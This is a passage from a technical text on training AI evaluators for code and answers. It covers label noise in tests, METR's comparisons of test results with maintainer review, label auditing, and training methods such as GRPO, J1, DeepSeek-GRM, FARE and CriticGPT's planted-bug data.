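Small failure rates add up when a patch has to pass every test. If each of 50 tests fails at random in 1% of runs, a correct patch passes all 50 only 0.99⁵⁰ of the time, or about 61%. The developer would label nearly four in ten correct patches as faulty.

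### Using more tests

One response to unreliable tests is to write many of them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) by training a small model, CodeRM-8B, to write tests. For each problem, a policy wrote 100 solutions, CodeRM-8B wrote 100 tests, and the researchers kept the solution that passed the most tests. On HumanEval Plus, a set of Python problems with thorough tests of its own, this raised Llama3-8B's success rate from 53.6%, for a solution picked at random, to 72.0%. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger policy, gained less, from 83.0% to 86.4%. Extra tests helped most on the hardest problems.

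The researchers also measured how well the tests separated correct solutions from incorrect ones.

| | One test | 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 80.5% |
| Correct solutions rejected | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Incorrect solutions accepted | 11.2% | 16.5% |

With 100 tests, accuracy was higher and far fewer correct solutions failed, but more incorrect solutions passed. The voting rule probably explains this. A model-written test may be wrong and fail a correct solution, and the other tests outvote it. They also outvote a sound test that catches a rare bug. If 3 of 100 tests for `last_n` set *n* to 0, the faulty version passes the other 97.

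If a patch must pass every test, each added test can only turn a pass into a fail. Adding sound tests therefore catches more errors, but a single wrong test rejects every correct patch. This rule suits tests that someone has already checked. If the tests are unchecked, a vote across them is safer, but it can miss rare bugs.

Checking tests before using them avoids much of this trade-off. When Ma and colleagues built the training data for CodeRM-8B, they kept a test only if the known correct solution passed it, and they removed tests that failed to reject incorrect solutions from a weaker model. Training improved results on a second benchmark, MBPP Plus, by 3.0 points with the second filter and 1.7 points without it.

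### How wrong labels distort measured accuracy

Wrong labels affect the measurement of an evaluator as well as its training. Suppose an evaluator gives one of two verdicts and is right with probability *a*, and each label is wrong with probability *n*. The developer cannot see the truth, only whether the verdict matches the label. The two match when both are right, and also when both are wrong, since with two possible verdicts there is only one way to be wrong. If the evaluator's errors are independent of the label errors, then

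measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)*n*.

For an evaluator that is right 90% of the time and labels that are wrong 10% of the time, this gives 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. A perfect evaluator would score 0.90. Solving for *a* gives *a* = (*m* − *n*)/(1 − 2*n*), where *m* is the measured accuracy, so a developer who has estimated *n* from an audit can recover the true accuracy. Given enough examples, label noise of this kind does not change which of two evaluators scores higher, but it narrows the measured difference between them. At *n* = 0.10, a true difference of ten points shows up as eight.

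Independence fails when the evaluator and the labels go wrong on the same cases. Let *q* be the share of cases on which both are wrong. Then, with or without independence,

measured accuracy = *a* − *n* + 2*q*.

With *a* = 0.90 and *n* = 0.10, *q* is 0.01 if the errors are independent, and the measured accuracy is again 0.82. If the evaluator errs only where the labels are right, *q* is 0 and the measured accuracy is 0.80. If it errs only where the labels are wrong, *q* is 0.10 and the measured accuracy is 1.00. An evaluator that is right 90% of the time can therefore appear to be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time.

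Training pushes evaluators towards the end of that range where they look better than they are. An evaluator trained on the original Django test would learn to wrongly accept patches without the text conversion, as the test does, and new patches labelled by the same test would not reveal the error. Difficulty can have a similar effect, because both labels and evaluators may be less reliable on hard problems.

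Random label errors and errors that follow a pattern also affect what the evaluator learns in different ways. If errors are random and less common than correct labels, the correct verdict is still the most common label for any type of patch, so the evaluator can learn it from enough examples. Random errors do make its scores less extreme. With 10% of labels wrong, the best prediction for a patch that is certainly correct is 0.90, which matters if the score later serves as a reward. If errors follow a pattern, the evaluator learns the pattern, and more data does not help.

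### Correct patches that maintainers reject

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review of the same patches.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent's patches passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 patches, 4 of which had passed the tests, and judged none ready to merge. All 4 passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, 3 had poor documentation, 3 had formatting or similar problems, 2 had other weaknesses in the code, and 1 did not do its main job correctly. The staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge.

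Four patches are too few to estimate a rate, the reviewers did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards. METR (2026) improved on all three points by recruiting four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues, without being told whether a patch came from a model or a person. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the models to write any.

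Maintainers' acceptance rates were roughly a third to a half of the test pass rates. Some of that difference reflects inconsistency among maintainers. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test pass rates on average, and METR concludes that about half of the passing patches would not be merged.

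The adjustment assumes that a good AI patch and a good human patch face the same risk of an unlucky rejection. That is plausible but hard to check. Standards may have risen since the projects merged the human patches, and the maintainers had to work without the automated checks they normally rely on. The AI models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study is therefore better evidence about what tests leave out than about what current models can do.

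The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. Only poor code quality clearly belongs to the proxy gap. A passing patch has a wrong label if it fails to fix the issue, and usually also if it breaks other code, because the tests should have caught both problems. METR's figure of one half therefore combines wrong labels with the proxy gap. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, problems shifted from failed tests towards poor code quality, so as policies improve, more of the remaining disagreement may be about code quality, which better tests cannot fix.

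Patches that maintainers wanted seldom failed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, but the result suggests that on these projects failing the tests is much better evidence about the maintainer's decision than passing them.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, tried to build the maintainer's standard into the benchmark. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a patch. In one task, the patch must send every warning through a new function called `LOG_WARNING`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is the same either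 way, so a test of the output passes. The maintainer would still refuse the patch, because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` might affect only the first line.

Some of these extra requirements are easy to check with a program. FrontierCode limits which files a patch may change and by how much, and it runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail. Each check supplies a known label for something that ordinary tests ignore, which narrows the proxy gap. For readability and design, FrontierCode relies instead on a language model's judgement. Cognition, which made FrontierCode, reports that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications than SWE-bench Pro.

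### Merge records as labels

A project's records of which patches it merged are a poor substitute for tests as training labels, because projects also reject patches for reasons unrelated to quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examines 353 rejected pull requests (patches submitted for review) written by coding agents. Only 35.7% showed signs of a technical failure. Another 31.2% were closed for process reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% had no evidence of why they were rejected.

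Merging also depends on who submits the patch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests that the same maintainers reviewed. Someone other than the submitter approved 35% of the agents' requests and 53% of the humans', a gap that may partly reflect quality. Among requests that nobody else had approved, projects merged 12% of the agents' and 61% of the humans', usually because the human submitter had permission to merge. In one project, the same deletion went through under a person's name but stalled under a bot's. An evaluator trained on such records would partly learn to predict the submitter's standing.

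Even a careful maintainer's decision does not settle whether code is good. Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, follow agents' code after it is merged and argue that developers should also ask whether it stays secure and maintainable.

### A worked case of the proxy gap

The following numbers are invented but close to METR's. A policy writes 1,000 patches, and 600 pass the tests. The test results are always correct about whether a patch does what the issue asks. Maintainers would accept 300 of the 600 that pass and 20 of the 400 that fail, perhaps because a partial fix is better than none.

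| | Maintainers accept | Maintainers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Fails the tests | 20 | 380 | 400 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

Suppose the evaluator learns to predict every test result correctly. If the developer treats "passes" as "acceptable", the evaluator agrees with the maintainers on 300 + 380 = 680 patches (68%), the same number as an evaluator that rejects every patch.

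The perfect predictor is still far more useful than one that rejects everything. Maintainers would accept 32% of all the patches, and 50% of those the evaluator approves. But the evaluator gives the same verdict to all 600 passing patches, so it cannot rank the 300 that maintainers want above the 300 that they do not. If a developer generates ten patches for one issue and six pass, the evaluator cannot help the developer choose among the six.

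Improving the evaluator's accuracy on the proxy question therefore helps only a little. The noise formula applies here too, with the proxy gap of 32% in place of *n*. If an evaluator predicts 90% of test results correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to what maintainers think, it agrees with maintainers on 0.90 × 0.68 + 0.10 × 0.32 = 64.4% of patches. Predicting every test result correctly would raise that agreement by 3.6 points, to 68%.

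The limit of 68% does not bind an evaluator that answers the maintainers' question directly, since that evaluator relies on transfer instead.

### Auditing labels before training

A developer can estimate the label error rate and the proxy gap before training begins. The procedure below draws on the audits above, and its sample sizes come from standard statistics.

1. Run the tests for every issue once on the old code and 20 times on the reference patch, and confirm that they fail and pass where they should. Twenty runs will expose a test that fails one time in ten with a probability of 88%, but a test that fails one time in a hundred with a probability of only 18%, so keep a record of failures during later runs as well.

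2. Draw a random sample of 200 patches labelled correct and 200 labelled incorrect, with no more than one patch per issue. One weak test can mislabel dozens of patches, as the Django example shows, so 200 patches from 20 issues would reveal much less. If 10% of a group's labels are wrong, a sample of 200 estimates that rate to within about 4 percentage points either way. If reviewers find no errors in 200, the true rate is probably below 1.5%. A second sample of problems that models usually fail is a good way to find unfair tests, but keep it out of the estimate.

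3. Give each patch to two engineers who know the project, at least one of them a maintainer, and bring in a third when they disagree. Hide the label and the patch's author. Ask first whether the patch does what the issue asks, and then, as a separate question, whether they would merge it. The answers to the first question estimate *n*, and the answers to the second estimate the proxy gap. Mix in some patches that the project has already merged, as METR did, to see how consistent the reviewers are. At half an hour per review, 400 patches with two reviewers each take about 400 hours.

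4. For a few dozen of the issues, ask a reviewer to write an incorrect patch that passes the tests and a correct patch that fails them. Lu and colleagues require both attempts for every FrontierCode task. This finds weaknesses that no existing patch has yet exposed but that a policy might find during training.

5. Combine the two error rates in proportion to the training data. If 60% of the labels are "correct" and 15% of those are wrong, while 5% of the "incorrect" labels are wrong, then *n* is 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.11.

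Most repairs should be to the tests, because correcting only the patches in the sample would leave the same errors everywhere else.

| What the audit finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| A test gives different results on the same code | Drop the test and recompute the labels |
| A test requires a name or feature that the issue does not mention | Loosen the test or add the requirement to the description; if neither works, drop the issue |
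| The tests miss an incorrect patch | Add a test that catches it, confirm that the reference patch still passes, and rerun every patch for that issue |
| A patch only recognises the test inputs | Relabel it as incorrect and keep it as an example |
| Reviewers cannot agree whether a patch is correct | Drop the patch |
| A patch is correct, but maintainers would reject it | Keep the label and store the maintainers' verdict separately |

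If the developer changed the label in the last case, "incorrect" would sometimes mean a bug and sometimes a matter of taste, and the evaluator could not distinguish the two. After the repairs, the developer should draw a fresh sample to estimate how many errors remain. The developer should also keep the maintainers' verdicts out of the training data, because they will be needed later to test for transfer.

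## Training an evaluator to give verdicts

Once developers have questions and audited labels, they commonly use one of three methods to train a language model as an evaluator. The first trains a classifier, which outputs only a probability. The other two train a generative evaluator, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It can learn from written judgements that reached the known label, or through reinforcement learning that rewards each correct verdict. All three methods can use the same labels, so the choice depends mostly on cost and on what the developer needs the evaluator to produce.

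### A classifier that outputs a probability

An evaluator trained as a classifier reads a task and an attempt and outputs one number, *p*, the estimated probability that the attempt is correct. Each of the policy's attempts has a label, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A training algorithm adjusts the evaluator's weights to reduce the error between *p* and the label. Cobbe and colleagues built their mathematics evaluator this way, and *V-STaR* (2024) describes the same procedure.

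The usual measure of error is binary cross-entropy, which *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) also uses. For *N* solutions with labels *y*ᵢ, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ [*y*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *y*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)].

Only one of the two terms counts for each solution. The faulty `last_n` has a label of 0, so if the evaluator outputs 0.6, the loss is −log 0.4, or 0.92. If it outputs 0.9, the loss is −log 0.1, or 2.30. The loss is therefore much larger for confident mistakes than for hesitant ones. If 70% of patches of some type are correct and the evaluator cannot tell which ones, an output of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss. This is why the output works as a probability, at least on material like the training data.

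The developer can add a small output layer to produce a numerical verdict or, as Shum and colleagues did, read the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". Cobbe and colleagues kept training their evaluator to predict the text of the solutions while it learned to judge them.

Where the labels compare two answers, the classifier gives each answer a score, *s*, and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference into a probability:

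P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B))).

If two answers score 2 and 1, the probability that the first is better is 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the better answer. Most reward models for RLHF work like this.

A classifier cannot write out intermediate steps, such as a trace of the calls. To judge `last_n` against its three tests, it has to go from the code to a number in a single pass.

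### Learning from judgements that reached the right verdict

A generative evaluator can trace the calls, but training it poses a problem, because the developer knows the right verdict and has no correct reasoning for the evaluator to copy. One answer is to let the evaluator write several judgements and train it on those that reached the known label. Wang and colleagues did this for *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, scaled the idea up to 2.5 million questions. Their evaluators, called FARE, come in versions with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters (8B and 20B for short). Each round of training goes as follows:

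1. The developer takes a fresh batch of questions, 50,000 for the smaller model and 250,000 for the larger.
2. The current evaluator writes four judgements of each question, with some randomness so that they differ.
3. A program compares each verdict with the label. It keeps one correct judgement at random, and drops the question if none of the four is correct.
4. Training makes the kept judgements more likely, and the updated evaluator moves on to the next batch.

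The loss over the kept judgements is

*L* = −Σ log π(*y* | *x*),

where *x* is the question, *y* is the whole judgement, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the evaluator would write it. Because *y* includes the reasoning, training reinforces every token (a word or piece of a word) in a judgement that ended well, sound or not. The filter is weak when there are only two possible verdicts, since an evaluator that guesses at random gets at least one of four judgements right 94% of the time.

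Some questions are so hard that none of the evaluator's sampled judgements matches the label. For these, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, told the evaluator which answer was best before asking for a judgement. The evaluator sometimes cut its reasoning short, especially on reasoning tasks, presumably because it no longer needed to work out the answer. Training on these judgements still helped a little, but leaving them out hurt performance less than leaving out the judgements it made without being told the answer.

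A developer can also train an evaluator to copy a stronger model's judgements. Xu and colleagues mostly avoided this because this teacher model writes differently from the evaluator, and the choice of teacher strongly affects the result. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) surveys training recipes and cites two more reasons for caution about supervised fine-tuning, or training on fixed examples. Huang and colleagues found that evaluators fine-tuned on established datasets became classifiers for particular tasks and did not gain general skill at evaluation. The developers of JudgeLRM found that fine-tuning helped less in domains that demand more reasoning.

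The order of the examples can also affect the results. Xu and colleagues sorted each batch so that training began with questions on which all four judgements were correct and ended with those on which only one was. For the 8B model, this raised the score for locating errors in mathematical solutions from 53.4 to 58.0, but slightly lowered the average for choosing between two answers, from 61.5 to 61.1.

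### Rewarding correct verdicts

Reinforcement learning also starts from the evaluator's own judgements, but it uses the wrong ones as well. The reward is

*R* = 1 if the verdict matches the known label, and 0 otherwise.

*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to train evaluators that compare two answers. It also points out that a reward based only on the verdict wastes any explanation a human annotator gave of why one answer was better.

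The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods need a second model, often as large as the one in training, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces it with the average reward of several attempts at the same question:

1. The evaluator writes a group of judgements of one question.
2. A program gives each judgement *i* a reward, *r*ᵢ.
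3. The algorithm computes each judgement's advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the group.
4. Training makes every token of a judgement more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the evaluator writes five judgements and their rewards are 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The mean is 0.6. The squared distances from the mean average 0.24, so the standard deviation is √0.24, or about 0.49. Each correct judgement gets an advantage of 0.4 / 0.49, about +0.82, and each incorrect one gets −0.6 / 0.49, about −1.22. The five advantages add up to zero. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by one less than the group size would give +0.73 and −1.10.)

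Two safeguards limit each update. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated evaluator divided by its probability when the evaluator wrote the judgement. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·*A*) − β · KL.

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct judgement by more than 20% brings no further gain, so one lucky group cannot change the evaluator very much. The KL term penalises distance from the starting model, as in RLVR generally.

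When every judgement in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the evaluator learns nothing from that group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks the share of such groups to measure how much signal training receives. With five judgements per question, an evaluator that is right 60% of the time on each question produces such a group 9% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time does so 59% of the time. Easy questions therefore use computing but contribute little to training.

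Dividing by the standard deviation also biases training towards questions whose answers vary little, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If only one of five judgements is correct, it gets an advantage of +2.0, whereas if three are correct, each gets +0.82. Removing the division removes the bias but gives less weight to hard questions that the model has just begun to solve, which may be the most useful.

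### J1, a full example

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO at Meta to train evaluators that choose between two answers. They trained Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 pairs of answers, without human preference labels. In the 17,000 pairs from WildChat, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the instruction. In the 5,000 pairs from MATH, a set of competition problems, the worse answer doesn't match the answer key.

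The evaluator is prompted to write out its reasoning and then name the better answer. The reasoning should include criteria, a comparison of the answers and, where useful, the evaluator's own reference answer. During training, the evaluator writes five judgements for each prompt. The smaller model was trained on eight A100 processors and the larger on 64.

Evaluators that compare answers often have position bias, meaning their verdict changes when the answers are swapped. J1's prompt tells the evaluator not to let the order influence it, but an instruction is not enough. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore put both orders of each pair in the same batch. This allows a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the evaluator picks the better answer in both orders. An evaluator that always picks the first answer gets an average of 0.5 under the ordinary reward and 0 under the strict one.

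They measured the effect on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of 12,700 pairs of responses to questions with checkable answers. The figures below are percentages for the 8B model.

| | Accuracy in each order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips, or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7 and 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Trained on one order per pair | 58.3 and 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Trained on both orders | 59.2 and 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
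| Both orders, strict reward | 58.4 and 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| Scoring one answer at a time | – | 53.8 | 9.4 |

Just showing the evaluator both orders made almost no difference here. The strict reward raised accuracy in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9% and reduced flips from 36.8% to 28.7%.

The strict reward made the evaluator's verdicts depend less on the order of the answers, but it didn't make the evaluator better at telling which answer is right. Accuracy in either single order stayed the same or fell slightly. The three accuracy figures imply that the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. Among pairs where the verdict used to depend on the order, slightly more became consistently wrong than consistently right. A developer who wants to avoid arbitrary verdicts will still want the strict reward.

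Most other changes to the training recipe mattered little. On PPE Correctness, an extra reward for using the right format lowered the score from 59.2% to 58.3%. A prompt that asked for an evaluation plan before the judgement gave 58.9%. Asking the evaluator to score each answer instead of giving a verdict gave 59.7%, so a developer can get scores from this kind of evaluator without losing accuracy. A bonus for more varied output made the judgements longer and more repetitive, and lowered accuracy on every benchmark.

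Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a negative reward for incorrect verdicts and report that it slightly harmed performance, which is odd because GRPO's normalisation should cancel the change. Replacing the rewards 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 with 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 gives the same advantages, +0.82 and −1.22. Unless the two runs treated unreadable verdicts differently, the differences between their scores are probably chance and can be used to estimate the noise. The scores differed by 0.1 points on PPE Correctness, but by 2.9 on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, and by 6.3 on FollowBenchEval, which has 205. By this standard, the strict reward's gain of 4.8 points on PPE Correctness looks real, but small differences on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are weak evidence.

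Comparing J1 with EvalPlanner, an earlier evaluator trained on the same pairs, comes closest to a fair test of the algorithm. EvalPlanner's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of judgements written in advance and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. On PPE Correctness, J1 scored 59.2% to EvalPlanner's 52.8% at 8B, and 72.9% to 70.2% at 70B. On RewardBench, the 70B versions were nearly level, at 93.3% for J1 and 93.8% for EvalPlanner.

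Part of J1's advantage may come from training on fresh samples, written by the model as it improves. *DeepSeekMath* compared two ways of training a model on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems. One used only solutions written by the starting model, while the other used new solutions written by the model as it improved. The two did equally well at first, but the second did clearly better later, once the improving model's solutions differed more from the starting model's. The experiment was about solving problems rather than judging answers, but the reasoning applies to both.

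### Scoring one answer at a time

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version of J1 that scores a single answer from 0 to 10, with one decimal place. The training data had no correct scores for individual answers, so they had the evaluator score the two answers in each training pair separately and gave a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score.

This evaluator scores each answer without seeing the other, so it cannot have position bias, but it can give both the same score. On PPE Correctness, the 8B version tied on 9.4% of pairs and scored the better answer higher on 53.8%. The strict-reward version chose the better answer in both orders on 43.9% of pairs.

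The comparison favours single-answer scoring, because an evaluator that compares answers has to be right in both orders. If a coin toss settled each tie, the single-answer version would be right on about 58.5% of pairs, almost exactly the same as the comparing versions in one order. At 70B, the same calculation gives 71.9%, against 72.9% and 72.3% for the comparing version. The two formats seem about equally good at recognising the better answer, with uncertainty appearing as flipped verdicts in comparison and as ties in single-answer scoring.

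Averaging several scores breaks most ties. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the single-answer 70B version from 65.0% to 74.8%. A vote over 32 judgements helped the comparing version much less, raising it from 72.9% to 73.7%. At 8B, the single-answer version reached 60.7% and the comparing version 61.9%.

Reading the probabilities behind a score breaks ties with less compute. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an ordinary prompted evaluator gave tied scores to 27% of pairs of attempts at computer tasks. They replaced the most likely score with an average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model puts 60% on a score of 7 and 40% on 8, the result is 7.4, which separates that attempt from one at 7.1. As they increased the number of score levels from 1 to 20, accuracy at telling successful attempts from failed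 ones rose from 73.1% to 77.5%. The evaluator was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no extra training.

The scores from J1's single-answer version have no fixed meaning. Scoring the better answer 9 and the worse one 8 earns the same reward as scoring them 9 and 1, so training teaches the evaluator to rank answers, not to use a particular scale. A developer who wants to accept every patch that scores above 7 first has to check, on labelled patches, how often such patches are correct.

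### DeepSeek-GRM and self-written principles

Liu and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a 27B evaluator, DeepSeek-GRM. It reads one or more answers, writes principles suited to the question, criticises each answer against them, and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. For a question about `last_n`, one principle might be that handling unusual inputs matters most.

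A preliminary experiment motivated the use of principles. On hard chat questions, an untrained Gemma model chose the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles written by GPT-4o and filtered to keep those that had led to the right verdict. GPT-4o performed equally well with and without its own principles. The filter requires the known answer, so it can't be used on new questions, but the result suggested that learning to write good principles was worthwhile.

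Training first fine-tunes the evaluator on its own correct judgements, leaving out questions it judged correctly every time. It then uses GRPO with a reward of +1 if the best answer gets the single highest score and −1 otherwise. Under GRPO, these rewards are equivalent to J1's rewards of 1 and 0.

Liu and colleagues tested their evaluator with and without fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It averaged 66.1 over their benchmarks with neither stage, 68.8 with only fine-tuning on correct judgements, 68.7 with only reinforcement learning, and 69.9 with both. Each stage alone gave nearly the same gain, and adding the other raised the average by about one more point. Removing the principles from the full version lowered its average to 67.5, so they contributed about as much as either stage did alone.

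Adding up the scores from 32 separate judgements raised the average to 71.0. Liu and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which judgements were sound, and counted only the half it rated higher. This version of the generative evaluator was the most accurate, with an average of 72.8.

A plain classifier trained from the same starting model on comparable data averaged 68.6, close to DeepSeek-GRM's 69.9. The classifier did better on PPE Correctness, where it was right 66.7% of the time and DeepSeek-GRM 59.8%. This is surprising because the answers in PPE Correctness are checkable, and one would expect DeepSeek-GRM's written reasoning to help most there. On RMB, another benchmark of answer comparisons, DeepSeek-GRM did better, scoring 69.0% to the classifier's 57.9%.

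### FARE and the value of more data

Xu and colleagues put their effort into data and kept the training method simple. About 1.4 million of FARE's 2.5 million examples came from existing datasets. They made the rest by planting errors in correct answers and by having 12 models answer questions with known answers. The examples cover five evaluation tasks:

- choosing the better of two answers
- finding the step where a solution goes wrong
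- deciding whether an answer matches a reference answer
- deciding whether an answer is correct without a reference
- rating one answer on a scale

Unlike J1, which often writes reference answers, FARE was designed not to write them. A wrong reference can ruin a judgement, and producing a solution is usually harder than checking one.

FARE outscored J1 on all three benchmarks that both groups used. The table gives each evaluator's accuracy before and after its developers trained it.

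| | JudgeBench | PPE Correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 8B | 32.3 → 42.0 | 54.7 → 59.2 | 54.0 → 73.4 |
| FARE, 8B | 48.3 → 55.7 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 78.1 → 79.2 |
| J1, 70B | 48.6 → 60.0 | 65.7 → 72.9 | 69.5 → 82.7 |
| FARE, 20B | 59.4 → 64.3 | 71.7 → 74.4 | 89.9 → 90.5 |

FARE's lead comes largely from better starting models, so its higher scores are not evidence that fine-tuning on a large dataset beats reinforcement learning on a small one. The smaller FARE scored higher before its main training than the smaller J1 did after training. J1 gained more on every benchmark in the table, with less than a hundredth of the data. J1's larger gains don't prove that its method is better either, because weaker models have more room to improve, and the smaller FARE had already been fine-tuned on another model's judgements when its "before" score was measured.

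FARE's wider range of tasks is a clearer benefit. The score for locating errors in mathematical solutions, a task J1 isn't trained on, rose from 38.3 to 63.5 for the smaller FARE and from 73.9 to 84.4 for the larger. Position bias also fell during training, without a specific reward for reducing it. Averaged over five benchmarks, the smaller FARE gave the same verdict in both orders 73% of the time before its main training and 82% afterwards.

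FARE's training also made a bigger difference in use than on the benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B wrote ten solutions to each of a set of MATH problems, and the larger FARE model picked one solution per problem. Its picks were correct 49.9% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the same model before FARE training, using the same prompt. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have scored 53.5%.

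Xu and colleagues trained FARE on both judgements with written reasoning and bare verdicts, so that a developer can skip the reasoning to save time. Without reasoning, the smaller model's average on the comparison benchmarks rose from 66.0 to 69.2. The larger model's average fell slightly, from 72.6 to 72.1, but its score for locating errors fell from 84.4 to 73.3. Written reasoning seems most useful where the evaluator has to search for something, and a developer should test whether it helps before using it.

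### Recipes from 2026

Work from 2026 has mostly refined these methods, and combining them is now routine. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains its evaluators in two stages, the second of which uses GRPO on about 164,000 examples. PaTaRM, another evaluator in the survey of recipes mentioned above, uses GRPO to learn single-answer scores from pairs of answers, as J1's single-answer version does.

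Models with no evaluator training pose the larger challenge. Kwok and colleagues' method needs only a capable model whose probabilities the developer can read, and they describe a workaround for when the developer can't. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 scored 84.9% on JudgeBench with a plain prompt, far above the larger FARE's 64.3%, and stronger models have appeared since. The main reasons to train a small evaluator on general questions are now the cost of each judgement and the developer's control over the model. The case for training is stronger when the task is specialised. With 15,000 more examples about code, the larger FARE gained another 10.5 points at judging the quality of test cases, and its average over three coding tasks passed that of a model six times its size.

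### Choosing a method

Fine-tuning takes much less computing power than reinforcement learning. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) trains an evaluator for biomedical answers from the same 8B Llama model as J1, using one A100 processor for fine-tuning and eight newer H100s for reinforcement learning. Given Liu and colleagues' results, it is sensible to fine-tune on correct judgements first and add reinforcement learning only if another point or so of accuracy is worth the extra computation. A classifier takes the least computing power to run because it generates no text, while J1 generates about 500 tokens per judgement.

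A classifier is the natural choice if the evaluator's score will serve as a reward or a probability, because reinforcement learning on verdicts discourages accurate probabilities. For example, if 70% of patches of some type are correct and the evaluator cannot tell which, approving each one with probability 0.7 makes it right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases, while approving all of them makes it right in 70%. The reward therefore pushes it towards approving every time, and how often it approves no longer reflects its uncertainty. Cross-entropy would push a classifier's output for these patches towards 0.7.

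An evaluator that compares answers is a good fit for choosing between two, preferably if it is trained with J1's strict reward and judges each pair in both orders. The number of judgements rises quickly with more answers. Thirty-two attempts at a patch make 496 pairs, or 992 judgements in both orders, whereas an evaluator that scores one answer at a time needs 32 judgements, or 320 if the developer averages ten scores per answer. As a compromise, Kwok and colleagues arrange the answers in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each answer appears once in each position, and then compare every answer with a few front-runners. With four front-runners, 32 answers take 150 comparisons.

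## Training an evaluator to write criticism

A program can grade an evaluator's verdict by comparing it with the known label, but written criticism has no such label. If the reward depends only on the verdict, an evaluator that rejects the faulty `last_n` for a wrong reason still receives full credit, so the reward would not discourage false criticism.

Developers can get around the problem in three ways. They can plant a flaw in the work, so that a rater can easily see whether the critic mentions it. They can have the policy revise its work in response to the criticism, and reward the criticism if the revised work passes the checker. Or they can have a checker test the critic's specific claim.

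### Planting the flaw

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted bugs to train OpenAI's CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family. Most of the training data came from the following procedure:

1. A contractor takes an answer from ChatGPT that contains Python code and edits it to insert a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code.
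3. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it doesn't, they try a trickier bug.
4. The contractor compares four criticisms of the altered code, three written by models and one made from their own description of the bug.
5. The comparisons train a reward model, which then supplies the critic's reward, as in RLHF.

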